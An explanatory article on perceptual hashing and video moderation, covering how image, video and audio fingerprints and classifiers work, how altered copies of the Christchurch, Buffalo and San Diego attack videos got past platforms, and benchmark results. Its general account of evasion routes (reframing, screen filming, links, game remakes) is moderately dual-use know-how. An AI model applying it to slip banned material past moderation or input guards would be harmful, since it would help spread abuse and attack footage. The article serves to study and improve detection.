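# What evasion of perceptual hashing and video moderation teaches AI input guards

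## What are perceptual hashes, video classifiers and AI input guards?

Perceptual hashing recognises copies of an image, video or sound recording even when the file has changed. A program reduces each item to a short string of digits, called a fingerprint or hash, so that items that look or sound alike get similar strings. Online platforms and police forces hold databases of fingerprints of material already identified as illegal or banned, such as child sexual abuse imagery, terrorist propaganda or intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes its fingerprint and looks for a similar one in the database, which is called hash matching. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) describes the purpose of the technique as limiting the redistribution of content, since somebody has to find and fingerprint a first copy before the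 platform can stop others.

Platforms also use classifiers, which are trained models that estimate what kind of content an item is without needing an earlier copy. Companies that run AI models use a related check, the input guard, which examines what a user sends before the model answers. All of these checks have to handle files that change as people share them. People sometimes alter a file on purpose to get it past a check, but often the change is unintended, as when an app recompresses a picture or someone films a television screen with a phone. After the terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Rosen reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook had blocked hundreds of variants (visibly different copies) of a single video.

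Microsoft began work on PhotoDNA, probably the best-known image hash, in 2009, and regulators are still extending the use of the technique. In May 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided to recommend hash matching against the sharing of intimate images without consent (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). By September it was warning companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against such images in place (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) followed in November with stricter rules on that material.

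### Exact copies and near copies

A hash function turns a file into a hash. It always gives the same hash for the same file, and the hash is far shorter than the file. A company can therefore search a database of hashes quickly. It can also share hashes with another company without sharing the pictures, which is important where possessing the picture is itself a crime. Davis and Rosen (2019) emphasized this way of sharing in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, when Facebook released two of its hash functions to the public.

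Hash functions can be cryptographic or perceptual. Even the smallest change to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives the example of an image with a single altered pixel, whose new hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Engineers call this the avalanche effect and want it because it means that two equal hashes almost certainly came from the same file. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) accordingly define a cryptographic match as one where the two hashes are identical.

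The avalanche effect is a problem for moderation. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) point out in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test by Australian police and university researchers, that cryptographic functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 find identical files extremely well but are, by design, useless for finding similar ones. The files that investigators encounter have nearly always changed a little, through a new format or an added caption, and often as a by-product of the service that carried them. Audio has the same problem. American Archive's *Adventures in Perceptual Hashing* (2017) compares a song in the high-quality FLAC format with an MP3 copy. The two sound the same to a listener, but their checksums don't match because their data is completely different.

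A perceptual hash function works on the picture as a viewer would see it, or the sound as a listener would hear it, regardless of how the file stores it. Similar input is meant to give similar output. Comparing perceptual hashes gives a less certain result than comparing cryptographic ones, where any mismatch proves that the files differ. Perceptual hashes differ by degrees, so somebody has to decide how far apart two can be and still count as a match. Even so, under the British draft code, providers should use perceptual matching, and may use cryptographic matching only for video, where their set of hashes does not allow anything better.

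### A fingerprint of 25 bits

Ofcom works through an example using a simplified version of a function called average hash, or aHash. The program converts a colour photograph to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and replaces each square with its average shade. It then calculates the average of all 25 squares and writes 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than that average. Reading the grid row by row gives the fingerprint 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

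A viewer could not tell from these 25 bits what the photograph shows, but small changes to the picture alter few of them. If somebody brightens the whole picture slightly, the overall average rises along with the squares, so most of the comparisons come out as before. Changing the file format also has little effect, because it hardly changes the average shade of a large square.

Now take an invented copy. Someone has saved the picture at lower quality and a small logo has landed in the bottom right corner. Two squares have tipped over to the other side of the average:

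```
original   01000 01010 01010 01111 11011
copy       01000 01010 01110 01111 11010
```

The usual measure of difference between two such strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Here it is 2. Dividing by the length gives the normalised Hamming distance, which *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) describes as the ratio of differing bits. In this example it is 2/25, or 0.08. Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures should match at about half their positions by chance, so their distance should be near 0.5.

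The match threshold is the largest distance that the operator still counts as a match. With a threshold of 0.10, the copy at distance 0.08 matches, and the platform can block it or send it to a moderator. With a threshold of 0.05, the same copy goes through and becomes a false negative, a harmful item that the system missed. Raising the threshold makes false positives, harmless items that the system flags, more likely.

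A 25-bit fingerprint, for example, can take 33,554,432 different values. A threshold of 0.10 allows up to two differing bits, and 326 values lie that close to the original (the original itself, 25 with one bit changed and 300 with two). Raising the threshold to 0.20 allows up to five differing bits and increases the number to 68,406. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were spread evenly over all possible values, the chance of an accidental match would rise from about one in 103,000 to about one in 490. Accidental matches are more likely than that in practice, because many photographs share a layout, such as sky at the top or a face in the middle, and their fingerprints are therefore not spread evenly.

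In Ofcom's general definition, a k-bit perceptual hash function turns any item s into a string of k zeros and ones. A distance d, from 0 to 1, measures how far apart two strings are. Item s matches the database if d(hash of s, h′) ≤ ε for at least one hash h′ in the database, where ε is the threshold. The distance should be within ε for similar items with some high probability δ₁, and above ε for dissimilar items with some high probability δ₂. The false negative rate is 1 − δ₁ and the false positive rate is 1 − δ₂. A perfect function would have both probabilities at 100 per cent, but no such function is known.

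If the largest distance measured between an original and its altered copy is smaller than the smallest measured between unrelated pictures, any threshold in the gap separates the two groups without error. If the two ranges overlap, as McKeown explains, every threshold produces errors, and the operator can only trade false positives against false negatives. In the British draft code, Ofcom would require providers to balance precision (the share of flagged items that really are banned) against recall (the share of banned items that the system flags), record how they did so, and review the balance at least every six months.

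Working systems use longer hashes than the toy example. PDQ, one of the two functions that Facebook released in 2019, produces 256 bits. According to Dalins and colleagues, its developers suggest treating a distance of 30 bits or less as a confident match, while two randomly chosen hashes should differ in about 128. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) shows a picture whose heavily compressed copy differs from it in 2 bits, and a quite different picture that differs in 120. Distances in between are harder to interpret. *MONET* is a large collection of images for training picture generators, and its builders compared 64-bit hashes to remove duplicates. *MONET* (2026) reports that at distances of 0, 2 and 4 the groups consisted of true copies with small differences in compression, resolution or colour. At larger distances, the groups began to mix true copies with unrelated pictures that had a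 similar layout.

### Squares, waves and neural networks

Most image hashes start like the toy example, by converting the picture to greyscale and making it much smaller, but differ in what they do next. Ofcom and the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) both sort them into the same three families.

The first family divides the picture into squares and records something about each. aHash records whether each square is brighter than average, while difference hash, or dHash, records whether each point is brighter than its neighbour to the right. PhotoDNA also belongs to this family. Microsoft developed it with Dartmouth College because the same abuse photographs kept circulating, and offenders could evade exact matching by slightly resizing a photograph or adding a small mark. Microsoft describes the method only in outline. PhotoDNA converts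 the picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each small square, and these numbers form the signature. According to Ofcom's description of the family, such a number can represent the strength of the edges in a square. Many platforms and police forensic tools now use PhotoDNA, and *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* describes it as one of the most widely used hashes of its kind.

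The second family of hashes treats a greyscale image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform gives the weight of each pattern. The broad, low-frequency patterns carry the overall layout, which tends to survive when a file is recompressed or resized, and the ripples carry detail. These hashes therefore keep only the weights of the broad patterns. For example, pHash shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 points, applies the transform and keeps an 8 by 8 block of low-frequency weights. It then writes 1 for each weight above the block's median and 0 for each weight below it, which produces a 64-bit hash.

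PDQ is a descendant of pHash that uses a 16-by-16 block, which gives it a 256-bit hash. It sets each bit by comparing a value in the block with the median, so a normal hash has as many ones as zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits. PDQ also returns a quality score, which is low for images with almost no features, such as a picture of a blank wall. The hashes of two different blank walls could easily be close, so an operator can set low-scoring hashes aside.

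The third family uses a neural network to reduce the picture. Ofcom's example is NeuralHash, which Apple announced in August 2021 as part of a plan to find known abuse images in its customers' photo storage. A convolutional network, which repeatedly merges neighbouring pixels, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a second step turns the list into bits. The network is trained to give pictures that look alike the same result. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a copy that is slightly cropped, slightly resized or in black and white gets exactly the same hash as its original.

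Each bit in an aHash or dHash string corresponds to a particular place in the picture. McKeown tested this on 20,000 photographs by putting the same patch in the same part of every picture, and the affected bits formed a clear block in the matching corner of the hash. The wave-based hashes gave a regular pattern of rows and columns, while NeuralHash, a learned hash, gave something that looked like noise. An engineer trying to understand an error can therefore compare two aHash strings and see roughly where the pictures differ, but probably can't do this with a learned hash, at least not by eye.

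### Fingerprints for video and sound

A video is a series of still pictures, so the simplest way to fingerprint one is to take frames from it and hash each. PhotoDNA for Video, which Microsoft released in 2018, does this, as does vPDQ, an open-source function that applies PDQ to frames at a fixed interval. At one frame a second, a five-minute video becomes a list of 300 hashes, each with a timestamp and a quality score. Taking only some of the frames is called frame sampling, and it saves computation because the same video at 30 frames a second has 9,000 frames.

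*Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, the function's public documentation on PyPI, describes how the program then compares the two lists. It takes each frame of the upload and looks for a frame in the known video within the PDQ threshold, then does the same in the other direction, ignoring the order of the frames. This gives the percentage of the known video that appears in the upload and the percentage of the upload that comes from the known video. The operator sets a minimum for each. If the operator requires most of the known video to be present but sets no minimum for the upload, the program will find a banned clip in the middle of a longer recording.

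Frame lists are flexible, but searching them takes a lot of computation. Comparing a five-minute upload with one known video of the same length takes up to 90,000 frame comparisons. With a million such videos, it takes up to 90 billion, so a real system needs a quicker way to rule out most candidates first.

The other approach makes a single fingerprint for the whole video. Facebook's second release of 2019, TMK+PDQF, works this way. As Dalins and colleagues describe it, the program resamples the video to 15 frames a second and computes a description of each frame with a variant of PDQ that keeps the full numbers instead of rounding them to bits. It then averages these descriptions over several different periods, weighting the averages with sine and cosine functions to keep some information about timing. The fingerprint always takes up 258 kilobytes, however long the video is. Its first kilobyte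 is a plain average over all the frames, which is enough to tell most videos apart, so the system compares that part first and compares the rest only if the first part matches. Both comparisons use a similarity score, so a high number means a match, whereas a high distance means a difference. The fixed size makes searching much simpler. TMK+PDQF is best suited to finding copies of a whole video, while vPDQ can also find extracts.

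Neither method analyzes sound, which requires audio fingerprints. These are, if anything, more mature, because the music business has wanted them for a long time. The open-source Chromaprint, for example, first converts every recording to the same sampling rate, so that differences in format don't affect the fingerprint. It then records which of the twelve notes of the scale are sounding at each moment and stores the result as a series of whole numbers. Shazam, a phone app that can identify a song playing in a noisy bar, compares a short recording with a database of audio fingerprints.

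Sound is useful for moderation because it can stay the same when the picture changes. Someone who films a screen with a phone changes the framing, colours and sharpness, but the phone still records the soundtrack. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) says that screen recordings of the Christchurch video were harder to detect than other copies and that the company added audio technology as a result. Rosen called that technology experimental at the time, and said it found videos whose pictures had changed too much for the visual systems to recognise. An audio fingerprint can't match a silent copy or one with music over it, so it complements visual fingerprints but can't replace them.

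### Matching a file and judging its content

Hash matching compares whole files, so it can find a picture of an attack without recognising that it shows an attack. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Nor can an ordinary hash pick out one person or object that appears in two otherwise different pictures. The only information about harm in the system is somebody's decision to add a hash to the database. If somebody added the hash of a holiday photo, the system would find copies of that photo just as well.

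Hash matching can find only known content, meaning content that someone has already identified and fingerprinted. Once Facebook had the original Christchurch video, it could fingerprint it and start removing visually similar uploads automatically. But for a live broadcast of a new attack, the database contains nothing to compare with.

To detect new content, an operator needs a classifier. Developers train a model on many labeled examples, say "graphic violence" and "not graphic violence", adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The model can then give a new item a score for each category. A video classifier typically scores sampled frames or short stretches of video and combines the results. The operator again sets a threshold, this time on the score, and again faces false positives and false negatives.

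Classifiers make different errors from hashes, though. A hash gives a false positive when two pictures have a similar layout, whatever they show, while a classifier tends to go wrong when things with different meanings look alike. Rosen's example for violent video was a live stream of a shooting game. If the system flagged thousands of those, he argued, reviewers might miss the real event among them. He also said Facebook's classifiers had not reacted to the Christchurch broadcast because training them took many thousands of examples, and footage of that kind was rare. Training methods have changed a lot since he said this in 2019, but it is still broadly true that adding an item to a hash database takes one file and works at once, while teaching a classifier a new category takes examples, labels and testing.

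The line between the two methods has also blurred. Neural networks can turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places pictures with similar content near each other, and a program can compare embeddings much as it compares hashes. Some networks are trained specifically to find copies, while others are general-purpose. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, note that the general-purpose networks capture meaning more than the identity of a copy. This helps when a copy's geometry has changed a lot, but it risks matching two different photographs of the same object. The hamburger rule therefore holds for classical hashes but starts to fail as fingerprints capture more of what the picture shows.

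The same tools can screen what users send to an AI model. A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text, so a user can upload a photograph and ask what it shows, or upload a recording and ask for a summary. An input guard checks what the user sends before the model answers, and can let the request through, block it or pass it on for closer inspection. It may use hash matching, for instance to catch known abuse imagery, or a conventional classifier, or a guard model, which is a model trained to assess requests, sometimes taking the picture and the typed question together. Hash matching can cover only part of that work, because a photograph the user has just taken has no earlier copy in any database, and the same harmless picture can accompany an innocent question or a dangerous one.

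## How did altered copies of attack and abuse videos get past the platforms?

The fullest public account of copies getting past a platform concerns the attack on two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. The gunman killed 51 people and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. Within a week Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for product management, published the company's figures. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. The original video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it.

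### Why nothing stopped the broadcast

During the attack Facebook had no earlier copy to match, and its classifiers did not flag the video. Rosen said they had been trained on too little footage of this kind. The video's resemblance to shooting games made detection harder, because even a low rate of false alarms adds up across the millions of live broadcasts Facebook carried each day. If there were two million broadcasts a day and a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, reviewers would get 2,000 false alarms every day while waiting for an event that might not come for months. More training examples would have helped, but when an event is that rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

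Facebook then had to rely on viewers to report the video. It gave priority to reports about live broadcasts, and to reports about broadcasts that had just ended only if they concerned suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose a different reason, so the report did not get the faster review. The New Zealand police eventually alerted Facebook, which says it removed the video within minutes. NZ Herald put the whole delay at an hour.

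Some people suggested a short broadcast delay, like the one television stations use. Rosen objected that a delay would also hold up reports from users, and therefore any call to the police. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* added that software might not recognise violence reliably in the seconds or minutes gained. It also argued for treating live broadcasts and recordings as separate problems. They were clearly separate in Christchurch, where Facebook had no fingerprint of the video during the broadcast, but recordings still got through after it had one soon afterwards.

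### 1.5 million copies in a day

Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Many later copies seem to come from that one. Rosen mentions a screen recording that showed a browser's bookmarks toolbar, which also appeared in many of the later copies.

In the first 24 hours after the New Zealand shooting, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload and took down about 300,000 after they had gone up. (Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report on a later shooting, adds the 1.2 million to the 1.5 million, which makes the total much too high.) On YouTube, attempted uploads peaked at one per second, according to The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019).

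Facebook's figures imply that, of the copies it found, it stopped about 80 per cent at upload. The figures leave out copies that nobody detected. If another 100,000 had stayed up unnoticed, which the published figures cannot rule out, the true share would have been 75 per cent. Just Security noted that Facebook had also left out how much users engaged with the copies and how long the copies stayed up on average. The 4,000 views are for the original video alone. There is no figure for the 300,000 copies, which may well have had a far larger audience.

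### Edits and accidents

Rosen attributed the 300,000 to the number of variants. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions in the first days, and about two months later a spokesman told NZ Herald that the company's database held more than 900. The 1.5 million removals average nearly 1,900 copies for each of the 800 variants, so most uploads must have repeated a version that was already circulating. Matching works well on repeats of a known version, but a new version gets through if it lies beyond the match threshold, and copies of it keep getting through until somebody finds one and adds its fingerprint.

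Rosen described a core group who worked together to keep uploading copies edited to defeat detection. A broader group made matching harder without meaning to, by filming a television or computer screen with a phone, or recording their own screen, and passing the result on. Television channels broadcast the video, and websites that wanted visitors re-cut and re-recorded it. Some sharers admired the killer, some were curious, and others wanted to condemn him.

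A matching system can't tell these people apart. A phone recording of a laptop screen has different edges, colours and sharpness from the original, and the fingerprint changes by the same amount whether the person filming was an extremist or a shocked relative. Intent does matter for what a platform should do about the account. Facebook put US$7.5 million into university research on manipulated media, partly to find ways to distinguish unwitting posters from people who alter videos deliberately.

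Facebook had found the official propaganda of groups such as Islamic State easier to handle. Committed followers share that material, but news channels don't rebroadcast it and few ordinary users share it, so it reaches the platform in fewer versions. Just Security added that such groups may control their videos much as a company protects its brand. A matching system could therefore have a good record against propaganda and still be unprepared for a video that news channels and ordinary users were spreading widely.

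Rosen did not say how many variants were deliberate and how many accidental, so nobody outside Facebook can say which did more damage. There is some independent evidence from other platforms. In *Digital Threat Report*, a study for the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, Squire used commercial software to search more than 20 platforms for footage of three attacks. The software found 12,246 copies of the Christchurch video from the day of the attack, 43 per cent of them on Twitter (now X). Most of the videos posted in the first days after each attack were direct copies. Some were shorter, or had a news-style caption or a logo on top, but differed little from the originals.

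This probably doesn't contradict Rosen's account. Platforms that check uploads against fingerprints remove plain copies and leave altered ones, while uploaders have no need to alter anything on platforms that check badly or not at all. Squire's count is also incomplete, because the software could find only copies that it could match, and it did not cover Telegram or the less moderated sites where such footage tends to stay up.

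### What sound matching added

Audio matching caught some of the filmed and re-recorded copies that Facebook's visual systems had missed, though Rosen did not say how many.

Squire's search by sound also returned more than 50,000 matches that had nothing to do with the attack, about four times the number of copies found from the first day. The Christchurch attacker had played music during much of the attack, five songs in all, and other people had used some of those songs in their own videos. Squire could remove the false matches afterwards, but a platform that automatically blocked uploads based on sound would have blocked many harmless videos. A sound match on a video like this one therefore needs a second check, either of the picture or by a person.

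### Copies that stayed online

In the weeks after the attack, a researcher looking for the video told NZ Herald that he could still find copies every few days on Facebook or Instagram, and sometimes on YouTube. Facebook's spokesman said the company took down each newly edited version when it turned up and added it to the database. This can block later copies of that version, but not the first one to turn up.

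Six months after the attack, NBC News found more copies on Facebook. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* puts the number at more than a dozen, while Squire writes of dozens, some posted in the first week.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, did its own search after twelve months and found eight versions of the video on Facebook. All were clips that appeared to have been up since shortly after the attack. Some looked like recordings of another device's screen. Others had music added, ran at a different speed or had no colour. Two of the eight opened with a warning about violent or graphic content, even though Facebook had banned the video completely, including short extracts in news reports. Presumably a reviewer or a classifier had recognised violence in those clips without connecting them to the banned video.

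Eight clips are very few compared with 1.5 million, but the group searched without access to Facebook's systems, so eight is a minimum.

Some copies stayed up without evading anything. When Squire looked again, five years after Christchurch, she found dozens of attack videos on X, many of them unedited. She reported 13. After 17 days X replied that none of them broke its rules, then removed 12 when her organisation asked for a comment. Vimeo removed six copies of the Christchurch video within a day, and when she reported ten more some months later, it removed those within a few days. A better hash would have made little difference to X's first answer, because Squire had already identified the videos and X decided to leave them up.

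### Buffalo and the move to links

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. Live moderation worked far better than it had during the Christchurch attack. Twitch told Ofcom that the stream had at most 28 viewers and that the company cut it less than two minutes after the violence began. But a copy spread, and millions of people eventually saw the footage. Ofcom thought one of the viewers had probably recorded the stream, though nobody has established who did it or how. Twitch said its own tools for saving video had played no part.

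The way the footage spread had also changed. Facebook told Ofcom that users on Facebook and Instagram had mainly shared links to copies on other sites rather than the footage itself. *Internet Trolls Should Not Dictate the Terms of Public Exposure to Hate*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that users had shared one such link more than 12,000 times on Facebook before its removal.

But the footage itself was also on Facebook. Media Matters, a campaign group, found several copies there and complained that the company was slow to remove them. Five days after the attack, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) could still find the video on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Reddit and other platforms, according to their account in HSToday. These findings show that video file matching was still missing copies. They don't disprove Facebook's statement that links were the main problem,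 because neither group measured the proportions of links and copies.

Posting a link to a video avoids matching because the platform receives only text. The video itself, which need not be altered, sits on another company's server. In this case, many of those servers belonged to small services with no access to the industry's shared hashes. A platform can keep a list of known bad addresses, but uploading the same file to another site creates a new address that isn't on the list. By 19 May, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps smaller platforms, had identified 105 unique copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms.

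The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body through which companies share hashes of terrorist material, had announced the year before that it would add addresses to its database. GIFCT acknowledged in its review of the Buffalo attack, *Incident Response* (2022), that this was not yet in place at the time.

Two years later, Counter Extremism Project researchers were still finding posts marking the anniversary on Telegram, X and YouTube, some with the violent footage (*Extremist Content Online*).

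### Memphis, and whether the response mattered

In September 2022 a man carried out seven shootings in Memphis, Tennessee, killing four people, and streamed part of the violence on Facebook Live. GIFCT started the same crisis procedure as after Buffalo, and its members again shared hashes, but the Memphis footage spread much less than the Buffalo footage. Ofcom concluded that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread". It attributed the difference to ideology and to promotion by a small, dedicated group of followers. The Buffalo attacker had modelled himself on the Christchurch attacker and had an audience waiting, while the Memphis shootings do not seem to have had an ideological motive.

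GIFCT started the procedure in both cases, so starting it can't explain the difference between them. The procedure may still have had an effect, but measuring that would require an attack like Buffalo in which nobody used it. In its summary, Ofcom credits the industry's schemes, and their crisis protocols in particular, with a "notable impact" on the spread of such footage since Christchurch. That could fit with the comparison if public interest in an attack determines how many people try to post the video, and the procedure determines how many of them succeed on the platforms that take part.

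Evidence on how widely the videos spread is also limited. For Memphis, Ofcom relied on the analysis of one organisation it had met, and gave no numbers. GIFCT publishes numbers, but they count the visually distinct items that members added to the shared database while the procedure was running, not how widely the videos spread. The figures for Memphis come from GIFCT (2022), for a shooting in Louisville from GIFCT (2023), for one in Perry, Iowa, from GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2024), and for San Diego from GIFCT (2026).

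| Attack | Procedure ran for about | Visually distinct items added |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | about 870 (740 images, 130 videos) |
| Memphis, September 2022 | 18 hours | about 50 (1 image, 49 videos) |
| Louisville, April 2023 | 16 hours | 1 video |
| Perry, January 2024 | 24 hours | 1 video and 1 image |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 46 hours | about 110 |

Buffalo produced about 17 times as many items as Memphis, but most of that gap consists of still images, and members could also share hashes of content featuring the Buffalo manifesto. For video alone, the ratio is 130 to 49, less than three to one. GIFCT warned that the Buffalo count did not show how many people had seen or uploaded the footage, but said it did show significant "adversarial attempts" to produce variants. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the count doesn't separate deliberate edits from filmed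 screens and news re-cuts, which the Christchurch experience suggests would also have added distinct items.

After Perry, GIFCT explained that a video can be shared any number of times and still need only one hash. It also said that a small number of hashes usually means there were few attempts to alter the footage, and that copies of the Perry video had not circulated widely on its members' platforms. Louisville and Perry therefore fit Ofcom's view that attacks differ a lot in how many people want to spread them, but they fit the opposite view equally well, because members who find the first copies quickly leave fewer for others to alter.

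A shooting in Indiana is harder to fit into Ofcom's explanation. It had no clear ideological motive, yet the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, writes in *Indiana livestreamed shooting proliferates on X and Facebook* that the stream spread easily on both platforms without a warning label. ISD could not tell whether GIFCT had started its procedure, but GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, which lists activations from 2019 to October 2026, has no entry for Indiana. Footage therefore spread relatively little after a non-ideological shooting where GIFCT used the procedure (Memphis), and easily on at least two large platforms after one where it apparently did not. This is very weak evidence against Ofcom's inference, because it compares only two shootings and nobody has measured their spread on the same scale. The interest of a dedicated audience probably does explain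 much of the gap between Buffalo and Memphis, but how much the procedure limited the spread after either shooting is unknown.

### San Diego, May 2026

On 18 May 2026 two gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego. According to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, which reconstructed the events from screen recordings, the gunmen were on a private video call with one person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, so there was no public broadcast for a platform to cut off. That person appears to have joined a Discord call on another phone and pointed its camera at the first phone so that somebody else could watch. The second viewer then recorded their own screen. CBS News counted at least three people who saw the attack live.

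A recording made in this way is already a copy of a filmed screen before it reaches any public platform. After Christchurch, Facebook had the original on its own servers and could fingerprint that first. As far as anyone has reported, no company that shared hashes had the San Diego original on its servers. Discord said it had found no evidence that the stream originated on its service, and Signal declined to comment.

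A recording of the attack later circulated, including on gore sites, which collect videos of real violence. *Gore and Violent Extremism* (Fisher and Bradley, 2025) had described these sites a year earlier. They are free to use, have no safety features for users or children, and hold thousands of videos of terrorist violence. Most also have buttons for downloading videos and sharing them to social media. Anyone who wants to put an old attack video back on a large platform can therefore get a new copy whenever the last one disappears, or just post a link.

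GIFCT started its procedure the day after the attack, and members added about 110 distinct items in two days. That is more than for Memphis and far fewer than for Buffalo, but GIFCT did not separate images from videos this time, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

The live audience shrank from nearly 200 views in Christchurch to at most 28 viewers in Buffalo and perhaps three in San Diego, but the footage spread each time. Cutting a stream quickly is still worth doing, if only to spare people who would have watched live, but one recording is enough to start the copying. Prosecutors have begun to treat the person who makes that recording as a participant in the crime. At the end of August, a North Carolina district attorney announced a murder charge against a 17-year-old for aiding and abetting the San Diego attack by recording the stream and passing on the attackers' writings, according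 to the Associated Press' *DA says a teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream* (2026).

### Remakes in video games

Some of the material now in circulation is new work rather than a copy. Squire found videos that rebuilt the scene of an attack in a building game and played the original sound over it, as well as songs that sampled the sounds of the shootings. In October 2026 TikTok removed 37 videos after complaints from GPAHE and another monitoring group. The videos included mass shootings re-enacted in a virtual-reality game, according to GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026).

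A picture hash can't match a remake of an attack video made in a shooting game, because the remake contains no frame of the original. Sound matching works if the maker has kept the original soundtrack. Otherwise, only a classifier or a person can recognise the remake. In 2019 Facebook worried that its systems would mistake shooting games for real attacks, but a system that has learned to ignore games will tend to ignore these remakes too. Telling a re-enactment of a particular massacre from an ordinary shooting game requires knowledge of the massacre.

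### Abuse and intimate video

Journalists and campaign groups could check the companies' claims about attack videos by searching for copies themselves. They can't do the same for child sexual abuse videos, which are illegal to possess in most countries, so the counts have to come from the companies, the police and the hotlines legally permitted to handle the material. With so little outside checking, an undetected copy of an abuse video is even less likely to come to light than one of an attack video.

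Abuse videos, like attack videos, change when people resize them or a service converts them. News broadcasts multiplied the versions of the Christchurch video, but they don't do this for abuse videos. Private channels probably matter more. Ofcom noted in its Buffalo report that services with closed groups or direct messages often run no automated checks in the parts they regard as private. A known video can pass through these channels unaltered because nothing compares it with a database.

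Intimate video posted without consent is hard to identify in the first place, because the same recording may be lawful on one account and abusive on another, and often only the person in it can say which. A classifier can recognise nudity but not the lack of consent. Somebody, usually the victim, has to identify the video before a platform can fingerprint it, and by then other people may have saved copies. Hash matching can then block further uploads, but only on services that hold the video's hash.

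## How well does perceptual matching hold up in controlled tests?

Platforms can count only the copies they catch. In a controlled test, researchers make the altered copies themselves, so they know which files should match and can count the misses. They can also compare unrelated images and count the false matches. The public tests agree fairly well on what hashes can and can't do, but most of them use still images.

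### Tests from 2019 and 2023

Dalins and colleagues tested whether PDQ and TMK+PDQF, which Facebook had just released, would still match altered files to their originals at the thresholds the algorithms' developers recommended. They used a script to alter each of 225,887 images and 3,366 videos in several ways. The files came from ten Australian police investigations, and officers had reviewed and classed all of them as child abuse material, which very few researchers are allowed to handle.

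Part of the motive was the welfare of investigators, who have to look at a copy again whenever software fails to recognise it. By a conservative estimate in the same paper, this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement.

PDQ matched 99.96 per cent of images after a change of format, and nearly 95 per cent still had exactly the same hash. TMK+PDQF matched every video after changes of format, compression and resolution. A little added text rarely prevented a match with either function. Both missed many more copies when the edit changed the framing or added something large.

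Dalins and colleagues regarded changes of framing as adversarial, meaning that people make them to defeat detection. This is often wrong, since many people changed the framing of the Christchurch videos just by filming a screen.

The Australian test measured missed copies but not false matches. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, measured the distances between hashes, on which both depend. They tested six hashing algorithms, including PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash, on a million photographs from Flickr. They altered 250,000 of the photographs in seven ways and compared each copy with its original. They also compared every photograph with 50 others chosen at random, for a total of about 50 million comparisons between pictures that should not match.

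For unrelated pictures, PDQ gave an average distance of 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.032. The standard deviation would be 0.031 if all 256 bits were independent coin tosses, so PDQ is very close to ideal. Wavehash, which has 64 bits, had a standard deviation of 0.124, about twice what coin tosses would give, and it assigned the same hash to 5,527 photographs. A platform that added that hash to its database because of one banned picture would block thousands of harmless ones.

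On average, compression changed fewer than 1 per cent of the bits in each of the five hashes in this part of the test. But for every hash, there was at least one picture for which compression changed a third of the bits or more. Even at a rate of one failure in 250,000, a large platform will meet such pictures regularly.

McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024) warned in *PHASER* that these oddities often go undocumented, and they released open-source software for evaluating hashes. The million-image test left out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* partly filled that gap in 2024 and found much the same pattern, in that PhotoDNA resisted compression well and changes of framing less well.

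### The October 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues best shows the current state of the field. It covers 35 fingerprinting methods (21 for images, six for sound and eight for video) and 79 kinds of alteration. It evaluates fingerprints for recovering a file's record of origin, a slightly different task from moderation. Some publishers attach a signed record to a file, but platforms often strip it out during upload. A service can then use a fingerprint to look the record up again. This lookup works the same way as a search for banned material, although mistakes have different consequences.

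The researchers work for a company that develops provenance software but developed none of the methods in the test. They left out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about the hash that platforms use most against abuse imagery.

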